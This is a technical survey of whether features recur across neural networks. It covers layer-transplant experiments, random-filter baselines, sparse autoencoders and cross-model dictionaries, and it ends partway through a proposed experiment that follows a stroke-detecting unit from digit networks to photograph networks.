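Transplants test whether weights are useful for a new task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues introduced the standard method in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new, randomly initialized later layers on B.

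A drop in accuracy could have two causes. The copied features may be specialised for A, or the copying may have separated layers that had adapted to each other during training. In the second case, the new upper layers may fail to find weights that work with the frozen ones, even though such weights exist. To distinguish these causes, Yosinski and colleagues also copied the first n layers of the B network, froze them and retrained the rest on B again. These features can't be specialised for the wrong task, so any loss must come from broken co-adaptation:

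```
loss from broken co-adaptation = accuracy of B network − accuracy with frozen B layers
loss from specialised features = accuracy with frozen B layers − accuracy with frozen A layers
```

The original B network scored 62.5 per cent. If the score were 58 per cent with frozen B layers and 55 per cent with frozen A layers (invented numbers), broken co-adaptation would account for 4.5 points of the 7.5-point drop and specialisation for the other 3.

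In the experiment, the first two layers transferred almost perfectly. With three to five frozen layers, accuracy fell mainly because of broken co-adaptation, which was worst at layers 4 and 5. With six or seven frozen layers, it fell mainly because the features were specialised. So in the middle layers, where Pospisil and colleagues found units that respond to parts of object boundaries, much of the loss comes from broken co-adaptation rather than specialised features.

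The researchers then made the tasks as different as ImageNet allows by splitting it into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 points for the random halves. For this split, they don't report a control in which the frozen layers come from the same half. That control lost almost no accuracy at layer 7 in the random split, so most of the 25-point drop probably reflects specialisation.

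Networks whose copied layers continued to learn were on average 1.6 points more accurate than a network trained only on B. The source images can therefore still affect a network after long fine-tuning on other images.

Later studies give mixed evidence on whether the first layers are the most general. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) reports very low transferability for the first layer on every dataset it tested, including other photographs of natural scenes. In Gavrikov and Keuper's database, too, classifiers differ most from each other in their first and last layers. However, *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) finds highly consistent first-layer filters in different architectures trained on ImageNet. It also finds that freezing the first layer of a VGG network barely changes its accuracy on CIFAR-10 if the network is deep enough.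 First-layer filters may therefore recur without being necessary, because later layers can compensate for poor ones.

### Do deep filters stay general?

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, dispute the conclusion that deeper filters become more specialised. They studied networks with depthwise separable convolutions, which split the work of a convolutional layer into two steps:

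1. A depthwise layer applies one filter to each channel separately.
2. A pointwise layer combines the filtered channels in a weighted sum at each position.

An ordinary layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and filters of 7 by 7 pixels has 200,704 weights. The separable version has 3,136 depthwise weights, which determine the local patterns the layer can detect in each channel, and 4,096 pointwise weights, which determine how it combines them.

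The hypothesis is that there are sets of "master key" filters that suit any visual data, and that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with man-made and natural classes on ConvNeXt Tiny, a recent network with 18 depthwise layers. They moved and froze only the depthwise filters, and trained the pointwise layers afresh:

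| Depthwise filters in the network for natural classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned on natural classes | 86.9% |
| All 18 layers from the man-made network | 86.9% |
| The same filters, shuffled between layers | 86.2% |
| Only the first three layers' filters, repeated throughout | 86.9% |

Babaiee and colleagues' result need not contradict that of Yosinski and colleagues, because the experiments transplant different things. Yosinski and colleagues froze complete layers, including the weights that combine channels. Babaiee and colleagues left those weights free, and in the L and T example, those weights distinguish the two units. Their result shows that deep spatial filters are interchangeable, but deep units can still have very specialised roles.

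They also tried transplanting only the pointwise layers. On Food-101, a collection of food photographs in 101 classes, accuracy fell from 87.6 to 63.6 per cent even when the layers came from a network trained on the same photographs. They suggest that transplanting broke the co-adaptation between layers. If so, we can't tell from this test whether pointwise layers are specialised.

Their experiments with ResNets are a fairer comparison, because there they transplanted complete layers. ResNet-50 kept 92.5 per cent of its accuracy when all 49 of its convolutional layers came from the man-made classes. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, close to the level of the 2014 network. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if specialisation were inherent to deep layers, deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it than shallower ones.

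Another explanation is that larger networks provide more features. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and deeper versions, compared with 512 in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and the results split between the same two groups. With four times as many channels, it is more likely that some will help the new output layer classify natural classes, even if most are specialised for man-made ones.

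Babaiee and colleagues also reversed the experiment on ResNet-18, freezing the last layers and training the earlier ones. By the reasoning of the 2014 study, the results would imply that the late layers are general and the early ones specialised. This is a good reason for caution with all transplants, since the layers being trained can adapt to frozen layers before or after them.

### What random filters can do

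A successful transplant means little if random filters would have done equally well. When Yosinski and colleagues tried random filters, accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and almost to chance with three or more. But Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) found in *The Power of Linear Combinations* that the drop in accuracy depends on the architecture. They trained several networks on ImageNet with frozen random spatial filters. ResNet-18 lost 35 points of accuracy, but the networks with pointwise layers after their spatial filters, including ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, lost only 3 to 8 points.

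The reason is that a weighted sum of filtered images is the same as one image filtered by the weighted sum of the filters:

```
a(F₁ * x) + b(F₂ * x) = (aF₁ + bF₂) * x
```

Here x is a channel, F₁ and F₂ are filters, and the star means sliding a filter over the channel. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, so a weighted sum of nine random filters can reproduce any such filter exactly, including a stroke detector. The equivalence is only approximate in real networks because they have other operations between the two steps.

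Gavrikov and Keuper tested this by adding pointwise layers to a version of ResNet-18 and increasing the number of random filters available for mixing:

| Filters per output channel of the original layer | ImageNet accuracy, frozen random filters | ImageNet accuracy, learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no mixing | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

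On Fashion-MNIST, a small ResNet with 128 times as many random filters matched the ordinary network exactly, at 93.65 per cent.

Babaiee and colleagues report no random-filter baseline for ConvNeXt, whose pointwise layers can mix the transplanted filters. Random filters probably wouldn't match their 86.9 per cent, because Gavrikov and Keuper found that the advantage of learned filters grows with filter size, and ConvNeXt's are 7 by 7. Large learned filters vary mostly near the centre, whereas mixtures of random ones vary evenly throughout. Still, we don't know how much of the 86.9 per cent depends on the filters' specific shapes.

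Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, provide a stricter baseline. They drew random filters with the same covariance as a trained network's filters. This preserves the filters' general smoothness and central focus, but not the individual filters. On CIFAR-10, new networks usually did better starting with these than with ordinary random filters, and covariances from smaller networks worked especially well. For example, the covariances from a 32-channel network gave a 256-channel network better starting filters than those from another 256-channel network. They then developed a formula for the covariance that requires no training. In some cases, frozen filters from the formula did better than filters trained from ordinary random values.

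Much of what carries over between networks may therefore be broad statistics, but specific filters can also work well. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes eight idealised filters, each of which smooths the image and may then take differences between neighbouring pixels. A reduced ConvNeXt with only these eight was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own filters. The eight filters detect simple blobs and edges, which both strokes and outlines contain. This result supports the idea of general building blocks, but it does not show whether networks build the same curve or loop detectors from them.

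### From drawings and digits to photographs

None of these studies transplanted filters from an MNIST network into one trained on ImageNet. The closest result for pen strokes comes from Babaiee and colleagues, who trained ConvNeXt Femto, a smaller version of the network, on several datasets. One was Sketch, a collection of hand-drawn pictures of objects in 345 classes. They froze the depthwise filters from each dataset in networks for the others. As a control, they used frozen filters from an earlier training run on the target dataset itself. The changes below are in percentage points relative to that control:

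| Source of the filters | Training images | Change on Food-101 | Change on Sketch | Change on Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | +0.3 | +0.5 | +3.6 |
| Food-101 | 75,000 | control: 87.3% | 0.0 | +9.5 |
| Sketch | 50,000 | −1.2 | control: 66.6% | +11.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | −3.7 | −1.4 | +4.4 |
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 5,000 | −5.5 | −2.5 | +7.6 |
| Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 4,000 | −9.1 | −5.0 | control: 52.4% |
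| Flowers | 2,000 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −7.2 |

Filters learned from drawings lowered accuracy on photographs of food by only 1.2 points. Filters learned from CIFAR-10 photographs lowered it by three times as much, although both datasets have 50,000 training images. This gives some support to the idea that strokes and outlines call for similar filters. But a digit network is trained on only ten simple shapes, whereas the drawings cover 345 kinds of object, so we can't assume that its filters would do as well.

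Babaiee and colleagues conclude that filters from larger datasets transfer better, regardless of what the images show. The Food-101 results fit this conclusion, with losses of 5.5 to 9.1 points for filters from the three smallest datasets. Pets is an exception, since filters from Sketch helped more than filters from ImageNet. The gains on Pets are also hard to interpret because the network learned that task badly, reaching only 36.3 per cent when trained normally and 52.4 per cent when it started again with its own filters frozen.

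Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018) report the most relevant experiment for digits in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*. They trained a 40-layer DenseNet on each of SVHN (street photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then copied each network, froze its early blocks of layers and continued training the rest on another dataset. Transferring layers from the CIFAR networks reduced accuracy less than transferring layers from the SVHN network.

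Fayek and colleagues think this result arose because the CIFAR classes are more general than ten digits. Dataset size can't explain it, because the digit network had 598,388 training images and the CIFAR networks had 45,000 each. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, which would make filters from MNIST less likely to transfer well. The experiment had no control with frozen layers from the same dataset, so some of the loss may come from broken co-adaptation. It is also weaker evidence about handwritten digits because it used photographs of house numbers, which have colour, shadows and printed edges that pen strokes on a blank background lack.

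Features from MNIST may not even transfer well to other handwriting. In *Inter- and Intra-domain Knowledge Transfer for Related Tasks in Deep Character Recognition*, Kooverjee, James and van Zyl (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, froze all but its final layer, and retrained that layer on a larger set of handwritten digits from NIST, the American standards agency. Networks trained from scratch on the NIST digits reached an F1 score of about 0.98, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. The frozen networks did worse and were still improving slowly after 20 passes through the data.

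On a mixture of digits and letters, the frozen networks were much better at digits than letters. After one pass, they mislabelled every example of nine lower-case letters, including c, o and s, probably because most of these look like their capitals. Copying the MNIST weights without freezing them gave no lasting advantage over random starting weights.

However, Kooverjee and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 to 128 pixels across to match the NIST images, and they suspect that this contributed to the poor results. The enlarged strokes would be blurred, so filters suited to them might respond poorly to the sharper strokes in NIST. Freezing every layer except the last is also the most demanding version of the test. The early layers, where we would expect stroke detectors, might have transferred well on their own.

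## Features carried by groups of units

Transplanting filters into another network can show that a layer is useful for new images, but not what its features are. Matching individual detectors across networks misses any feature that either network spreads over several units. Some researchers therefore compare directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Others compare which images produce similar activations in each network, which doesn't require choosing directions.

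### How a feature can recur when no unit does

Suppose two features, p and q, vary independently and by the same amount. Network A has one unit for each. Network B also has two units, but they hold the sum and the difference, scaled to vary as much as p and q do:

```
A1 = p                A2 = q
B1 = (p + q) / √2     B2 = (p − q) / √2
```

Every unit in A has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with every unit in B, so each B unit accounts for only half of the variance in any A unit. Yet the two networks hold the same information, because a later layer in B can recover p as (B1 + B2)/√2 and q as (B1 − B2)/√2.

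The correlations shrink as units mix more features. If each unit in B mixes n features evenly, the correlation is 1/√n. With sixteen features it is 0.25, so a B unit accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in an A unit. In AlexNet, Li and colleagues found that even the units with the weakest best matches had correlations of about 0.3 with them. By that standard, all sixteen features would seem to be missing from network B.

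Kapoor and colleagues' rotation tests suggest that a ReLU limits this kind of mixing. But many layers, including the blocks of a vision transformer, have no ReLU at their output, and superposition can spread features over units even in layers that have one.

A researcher who already knows what p is can easily find it in network B by looking for the weighted sum of B's units that best predicts it. Finding features that nobody has named yet is harder.

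### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for dictionary learning, tries to solve this problem by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The network under study stays fixed, and the autoencoder learns only from its activations:

1. The researcher runs many images through the network and records the layer's activations, h.
2. An encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, z, with one number for each direction in the dictionary. None of them can be negative.
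3. A decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results to reconstruct h.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most of the numbers at zero.

In symbols:

```
z = ReLU(W h + b)
reconstruction = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + ...
loss = |h − reconstruction|² + α × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + ...)
```

The d's are the directions, and W, b and c are other learned weights. The constant α sets the penalty for using more directions. Instead of using this penalty, TopK autoencoders keep the K largest numbers for each input and set the rest to zero.

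Network B shows why the penalty helps. Suppose an image contains p at a strength of 1 and no q, so both of B's units have an activation of about 0.71. A dictionary with a direction for p can describe this with a single number, 1. A dictionary that contains only B's individual units needs two numbers, each about 0.71, for a total of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but the first has the lower penalty, so training favours the direction for p.

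The result changes if p and q usually occur together. When both have a strength of 1, B1 is 1.41 and B2 is 0. The penalty is then 2 for separate p and q directions, but only 1.41 for the mixed direction B1. The autoencoder would therefore learn "p and q together" as one feature, even if later layers use them separately. Dictionary learning could have turned strokes into whole digits this way in Anthropic's MNIST networks.

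*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging as one of three known faults. Another is splitting, where one concept is divided among several directions. The third is absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate on cases that a more specific one has taken over. For example, a curve feature might stay at zero on wheel rims because the dictionary also has a feature for wheels.

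One study tested autoencoders for CLIP and DINOv2 on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. Larger dictionaries had features that matched human labels better across a whole dataset, but those features tended to respond less reliably when only the labelled property changed. So a larger dictionary isn't always a better description of what a network represents.

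### Curve detectors between the units

Cammarata's team found ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that detect curves, with gaps between some of their preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the same network, each with two to eight times as many directions as its layer had units. Gorton then repeated the earlier team's test with drawn curves of many orientations and radii.

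Some of the learned directions closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations that no single unit covered. If another network had a unit for one of these orientations, unit matching would suggest that InceptionV1 lacked the feature, even though several of its units together carried it.

Gorton also examined 3b:359, a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Such curves seldom occur in the same place, which makes them good candidates for superposition. The autoencoder split the unit mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. To check whether the third was a mistake, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the third feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

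This suggests that the double feature was mostly a fault of the autoencoder. It also shows that the answer depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. A boundary unit in the same layer split similarly, into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

The study is an early report based on examples, as Gorton says, and it doesn't measure how the new detectors affect later layers. For layer 3b, Gorton trained only on the branch with 5 by 5 filters, which is one of the layer's parallel branches. In a later experiment on all the branches together, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so leaving out the other branches probably matters less for them than for other features, but their directions may still be incomplete.

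The drawn curves make this stronger evidence than most dictionary studies provide, and researchers could use the same drawings on a digit network.

### Directions that are easier to interpret than units

Units might still be the clearest directions in a layer, even if some features lie between them. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested this in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used k-means clustering to sort images into 256 groups with similar activations, then took one direction from each group to compare with the layer's 256 units.

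They scored each unit or direction by how similar its top five images looked, according to a standard computer measure of visual similarity. They checked this measure against people's choices in the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues. Agreement in early layers reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The clustered directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. The advantage held when Klindt and colleagues analyzed the more and less interpretable halves of the units separately. In another test, they added the activations of two units and scored the sum. Most sums scored lower than the better unit of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher, including some from pairs whose activations were uncorrelated.

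However, the clustered directions also had an advantage in untrained networks. Szegedy and colleagues' random directions exposed the same problem with top images, and k-means adds to it by grouping images with similar activations. The result is therefore good evidence that units aren't the easiest directions to interpret, but weak evidence that the network learned the easier ones.

Klindt and colleagues also tested whether their directions recur more reliably than units, but they used brain scans of eight people rather than several networks. The directions carried over between people better than single points in the scans did. However, the comparison favours the directions, because a direction can be rebuilt in a second person by averaging the responses to the same group of images, whereas a single point needs an existing counterpart.

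### One dictionary for three models

Researchers can compare dictionaries from different networks by training them separately and then looking for matching directions. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a single dictionary trained for three models at once. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with text) and a vision transformer trained to label ImageNet photographs, which the paper calls ViT. All three are transformers, so the study provides more evidence about differences in training than about differences in architecture.

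Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 concepts. At each training step, the procedure picks one model at random, encodes its activations as a few active concepts, and uses those concepts to reconstruct the activations of all three models for the same images. The loss is the sum of the three errors:

```
z = TopK(encoderᵢ(activations of model i))
loss = Σⱼ |activations of model j − decoderⱼ(z)|
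```

If concept 40 represents curves when the procedure encodes DINOv2's activations, it must also help reconstruct the activations of SigLIP and ViT on images of curves. This pushes each concept to represent the same thing in every model. Reconstructing one model's activations from another's worked better than predicting average activations, so the models share some information that these concepts capture.

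The researchers scored sharing in two ways. The first, firing entropy, compares how often a concept is active in each model:

```
firing entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log(number of models)
```

Here pᵢ is model i's share of all the occasions on which the concept is active. Some invented counts show how it works:

| Active patches in the three models | Firing entropy |
|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 1 |
| 150, 150, 0 | 0.63 |
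| 300, 0, 0 | 0 |

More than 1,000 concepts were at or near the maximum of 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, about what we would expect for concepts that mostly occur in two of the three models. Few were below 0.2.

But a concept could score 1 even if it were active on completely different images in each model. The second score, the co-fire proportion, accounts for this by measuring the share of a concept's activations in one model that coincide with activations in both of the others on the same patch of the same image. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, the proportion was between 50 and 80 per cent. The overall proportions were much lower, at 27 per cent for DINOv2, 33 per cent for ViT and 34 per cent for SigLIP. Many concepts that are equally common in all three models must therefore be active in different places.

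Thasarathan and colleagues found that concepts that often co-fire also contribute more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured. A concept that is active more often has more chances to co-fire, and it also has a higher average activation, which raises its importance score.

One of the shared concepts was curves. The researchers generated images that strongly activated this concept in each model, and found that DINOv2 responded more strongly than the others, particularly to larger curves. Other simple concepts also appeared at a larger scale in DINOv2. A shared curve concept can therefore be tuned differently in each model, and tests with drawn curves could measure the difference. This curve concept comes from the final layer, so it may have little to do with the early curve detectors in InceptionV1.

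Some concepts were active almost only in DINOv2, including lines that converge towards a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle, the top faces of boxes, and the corners of box-like objects. DINOv2 is trained to give consistent outputs for different views of an image and to predict hidden patches, and the researchers think this explains its sensitivity to geometry. Some SigLIP concepts responded both to a thing and to text about it. These cases show that training goals can produce features that similar models lack.

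The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each model and paired its directions one-to-one with the universal ones, counting a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the universal concepts, 38 per cent had a match in ViT's own dictionary, 26 per cent in DINOv2's and 23 per cent in SigLIP's. Random directions had no matches. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. Joint training may also create some of them, since the loss rewards any set of concepts that works for all three models.

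### What 162 models have in common

A shared dictionary becomes impractical for hundreds of models, which is why Mahner and colleagues compared similarities between images instead. They showed each of their 162 models 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, and calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs:

```
similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)
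```

The distance is between the two lists of activations, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows. Rotating the axes doesn't change distances, so networks A and B in the mixing example would have identical similarities. The method therefore detects shared information however a network divides it among its units.

The researchers then gave every photograph 50 weights, none of them negative, chosen so that the products of two photographs' weights add up to approximately their similarity:

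```
similarity of images i and j ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + ... + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀
```

A dimension makes two photographs more similar when both have a large weight on it. For example, a dimension that groups animals together would have large weights for photographs of animals. To score a dimension, the researchers paired it with a dimension in each of the other models, compared the two lists of weights in each pair and averaged the results.

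This gave 8,100 dimensions. The top score was 0.54, which is better than it looks because repeated runs of the factorisation on the same model agreed only up to about 0.84. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the bottom of the scale.

Chen and Bonner (2024) found a similar pattern in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined more than 200,000 principal components and tested how well the units of other networks could predict each one. Most components were specific to one network, but a small group recurred in many networks, at every depth they sampled. Some components of untrained networks were also highly predictable, so a component can recur without learning.

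#### Why the shared dimensions were mostly about objects

For each of 1,059 dimensions, Mahner and colleagues asked people whether the 64 photographs with the largest weights shared a concept (such as a kind of object), a visual appearance, both or neither. Raters found no common property in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions and 4 per cent of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 per cent had a conceptual theme, with or without a visual one.

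This fits the evidence that the units shared between networks are easier to interpret. But the factorisation itself may have produced some of the meaningless dimensions. If a dimension changes when the procedure is repeated on the same model, it will match poorly with dimensions from other models and probably look incoherent to raters.

Networks could still share strokes and curves even though the analysis found no purely visual dimensions among the most shared ones. The main analysis used a late layer, where many of the models need to separate kinds of object. The photographs were also grouped by object category, and each dimension describes a whole photograph. A short curve at one position could appear in a spoon, a snail and a bicycle, so it would contribute little to the overall similarity of any two images. The researchers also say their method can't recover features in superposition.

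When the analysis was repeated at three earlier depths, the more widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, and their conceptual content increased towards the output. The link between sharing and interpretability is therefore not just a product of the final layers, but the emphasis on objects is partly a product of them. Shared strokes or edges would be most likely to appear in the earlier layers, but counting "visual" dimensions can't distinguish them from colour or texture.

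The shared dimensions were also no more important to the models than the others. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the similarities. The loss was almost unrelated to how widely the dimension was shared. Shared concepts were more important in the universal autoencoder, but the two studies define importance differently.

#### How far training data matters

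The finding that architecture and training data don't explain sharing comes from comparisons that changed roughly one factor at a time. Among 64 ImageNet classifiers, differences between convolutional networks, transformers and other designs were not statistically significant, but the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a moderate effect. Models trained on the larger version of ImageNet scored about the same as those trained on the usual one. Seven CLIP models trained on different collections of captioned images varied less than a random set of seven models would.

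These are all large, varied collections of photographs. Narrower training gave lower scores:

| Models | Average sharing score |
|---|---|
| All models (median) | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50s trained for different visual tasks on one set of images | 0.05 to 0.12, by type of task |
| A model trained on varied images of objects | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| The same design, trained only on faces | 0.06 |

Among the ResNet-50s, which had the same architecture and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from images had the least widely shared. The face model is more relevant because it differs from its counterparts only in its training data, and its score was a little over half of theirs. This is only one model, but it suggests that training data matters little only if the images are varied enough. Handwritten digits are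 even less varied than faces, so a digit network might share less with photograph networks than the main result implies.

### Dictionaries that change when retrained

Any comparison of learned dictionaries is open to the objection that a different training run might have produced a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same activations and changing only the random starting weights. When each dictionary had about 131,000 directions for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. They concluded that a dictionary is useful for breaking down activations but is not a complete list of the features a model uses.

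The percentage depends on the definition of a shared feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, counts a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and decoder direction both have the same feature as their closest match in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A more lenient definition wouldn't remove the problem, because the autoencoders were trained on the same model, so any disagreement must come from them.

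In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one run, they counted how many other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

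The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Active features per input | Variation explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU version was the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable features fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8 per cent.

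The stable features also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much the predictions worsened. Removing unstable features did much less harm than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. If the same holds in vision models, a comparison limited to stable features would miss little of importance.

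A second reply is that unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. In the mixing example, one run might find p and q while another finds their sum and difference. Both pairs cover the same plane, even though the individual directions don't match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space covered by the unstable features in one run closely approximated the corresponding space in other runs.

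They then reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in general directions, and another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the first group almost every time, but features in the crowded plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that crowding can cause the instability, but it may not cause all of it in real models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* concludes more generally that an explanation can be stable at one level, such as a subspace, even when the individual components change.

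Curve detectors may be an example of a feature carried by a group of units. Two dictionaries could have curve detectors at different angles and still cover the same range, just as two networks can have stroke units that prefer different angles. Tuning curves would show whether the dictionaries cover the same range.

Retraining also provides a check that interpretability scores can't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. Similarly, Klindt and colleagues' clustered directions looked clearer than units even in untrained networks. A feature that people can describe but disappears on retraining is poor evidence of something the network learned.

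Gerasimov and colleagues also made dictionaries more stable by pooling the features from several runs, removing near duplicates, and building a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. They also cite Fel and colleagues (2025), who stabilised dictionaries for large vision models by tying each direction to examples in the data. However, a stable dictionary may still be wrong, because a method with a strong built-in preference could produce the same errors every time.

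The evidence from repeated training comes from language models, so the 30 and 75 per cent figures may not apply to vision. But the problem affects how we interpret the overlap of 23 to 38 per cent between the universal dictionary and the separate ones. An overlap of 26 per cent would be close to the best possible result if two dictionaries for DINOv2 alone shared only 30 per cent of their directions, but it would suggest that the universal dictionary contains mostly different features if they shared 90 per cent. To compare a digit network with a photograph network, researchers likewise need to know how closely each network's dictionary matches a retrained copy of itself.

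## An experiment that follows a unit's role from digits to photographs

No published study seems to have taken a stroke-detecting unit from a digit network and looked for units with the same role in networks trained on photographs. The experiment would take fairly little compute and effort, because most of the networks it needs are small and other researchers have already tried most of the methods.

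### The closest studies so far

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained the same convolutional network design separately on MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The design has three convolutional layers of 64 channels and two fully connected layers of 512 units. The trained networks correctly labelled 99.0, 95.3 and 91.2 per cent of the test images, respectively. The researchers repeatedly deleted a random half of a layer and recorded the damage to each class. In the MNIST network, the damage was greatest for the digit 7 and least for the digit 3. They concluded that a unit's importance cannot be determined from any single measure, whether the strength of its response, its class selectivity or the damage from deleting it.

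They did not match units between the three networks or test them with drawn strokes. They also trained only one network per dataset, so we can't tell whether the digit and clothing networks differ more than two digit networks would.

Two studies examined whether features learned from objects or scenes also work for letters. In *General object-based features account for letter perception*, Janini, Hamblin and colleagues measured how similar people find different letters, then trained convolutional networks to recognise either 26 letters or 1,000 kinds of object. They concluded that general object features can explain how people perceive letters. In *Letter perception emerges from unsupervised deep learning*, Testolin, Stoianov and Zorzi (2017) reused features learned from natural images to recognise letters, and found that this took only limited further tuning.

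These results make it more plausible that networks trained on photographs have features useful for recognising pen strokes. But a network could recognise letters from a mixture of edge detectors without having a unit that detects any particular stroke, so the results don't show that stroke detectors reappear.

### Step 1: fix the role in a digit network

The convolutional design from the 2020 study is a good starting point because an experimenter could test all 64 channels in a layer, and the design already works on three datasets. A fully connected network would be riskier, since Anthropic's researchers found whole-digit templates in theirs.

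*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) shows why digit labels can't establish a unit's role. It describes a unit in a fully connected MNIST network that responds strongly to 6, 0, 8, 4, 9, 5 and 2, less to 3, and hardly at all to 7 or 1. The unit might respond to curves, the total amount of ink, or ink on the left of the image.

An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by showing the network drawn strokes, for example 1,620 drawings that combine 36 orientations, five curvatures and nine positions. Every stroke should have the same length and width to keep the amount of ink constant. The experimenter would measure a convolutional unit's response at one place in its map and move the stroke within the patch of the image that the unit receives there. Varying the position matters because Pospisil and colleagues found a unit whose apparent preference for pointed shapes disappeared when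 they moved the shapes.

Activation scales differ between networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* deals with this by reporting responses in standard deviations. Here, each response could be divided by the standard deviation of the unit's activation on its own network's training images.

The other half of the role is the unit's effect, which is harder to compare because one network outputs digits and another outputs breeds of dog. One solution is to measure how much of the stroke each test image contains, using the same hand-built filter for every network. The experimenter then fixes the unit at its average activation and calculates

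```
effect = accuracy lost on images with the most of the stroke
         − accuracy lost on images with the least
```

If accuracy falls by 12 points on the 10% of images with the most of the stroke and by 2 points on the 10% with the least, the effect is the difference, 10 points. An active unit that has little effect on later layers would score about 0. Repeating the calculation for other equally active units would show whether 10 points is unusual. If two units have nearly the same tuning, the experimenter should also ablate them together, because either may compensate when only the other is removed.

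It would be better to follow ten units than one, and to choose them before training the other networks. Otherwise the experimenter might pick the unit that happens to recur and report it as typical.

### Step 2: change one factor at a time

The factors should change in this order:

1. **Random start.** Retrain the same network on MNIST from new random weights.
2. **Width.** Halve and double the number of channels.
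3. **Depth.** Add and remove layers.
4. **Architecture.** Train a residual network, a vision transformer and a fully connected network on MNIST.
5. **Dataset.** Return to the original design and change the training images.

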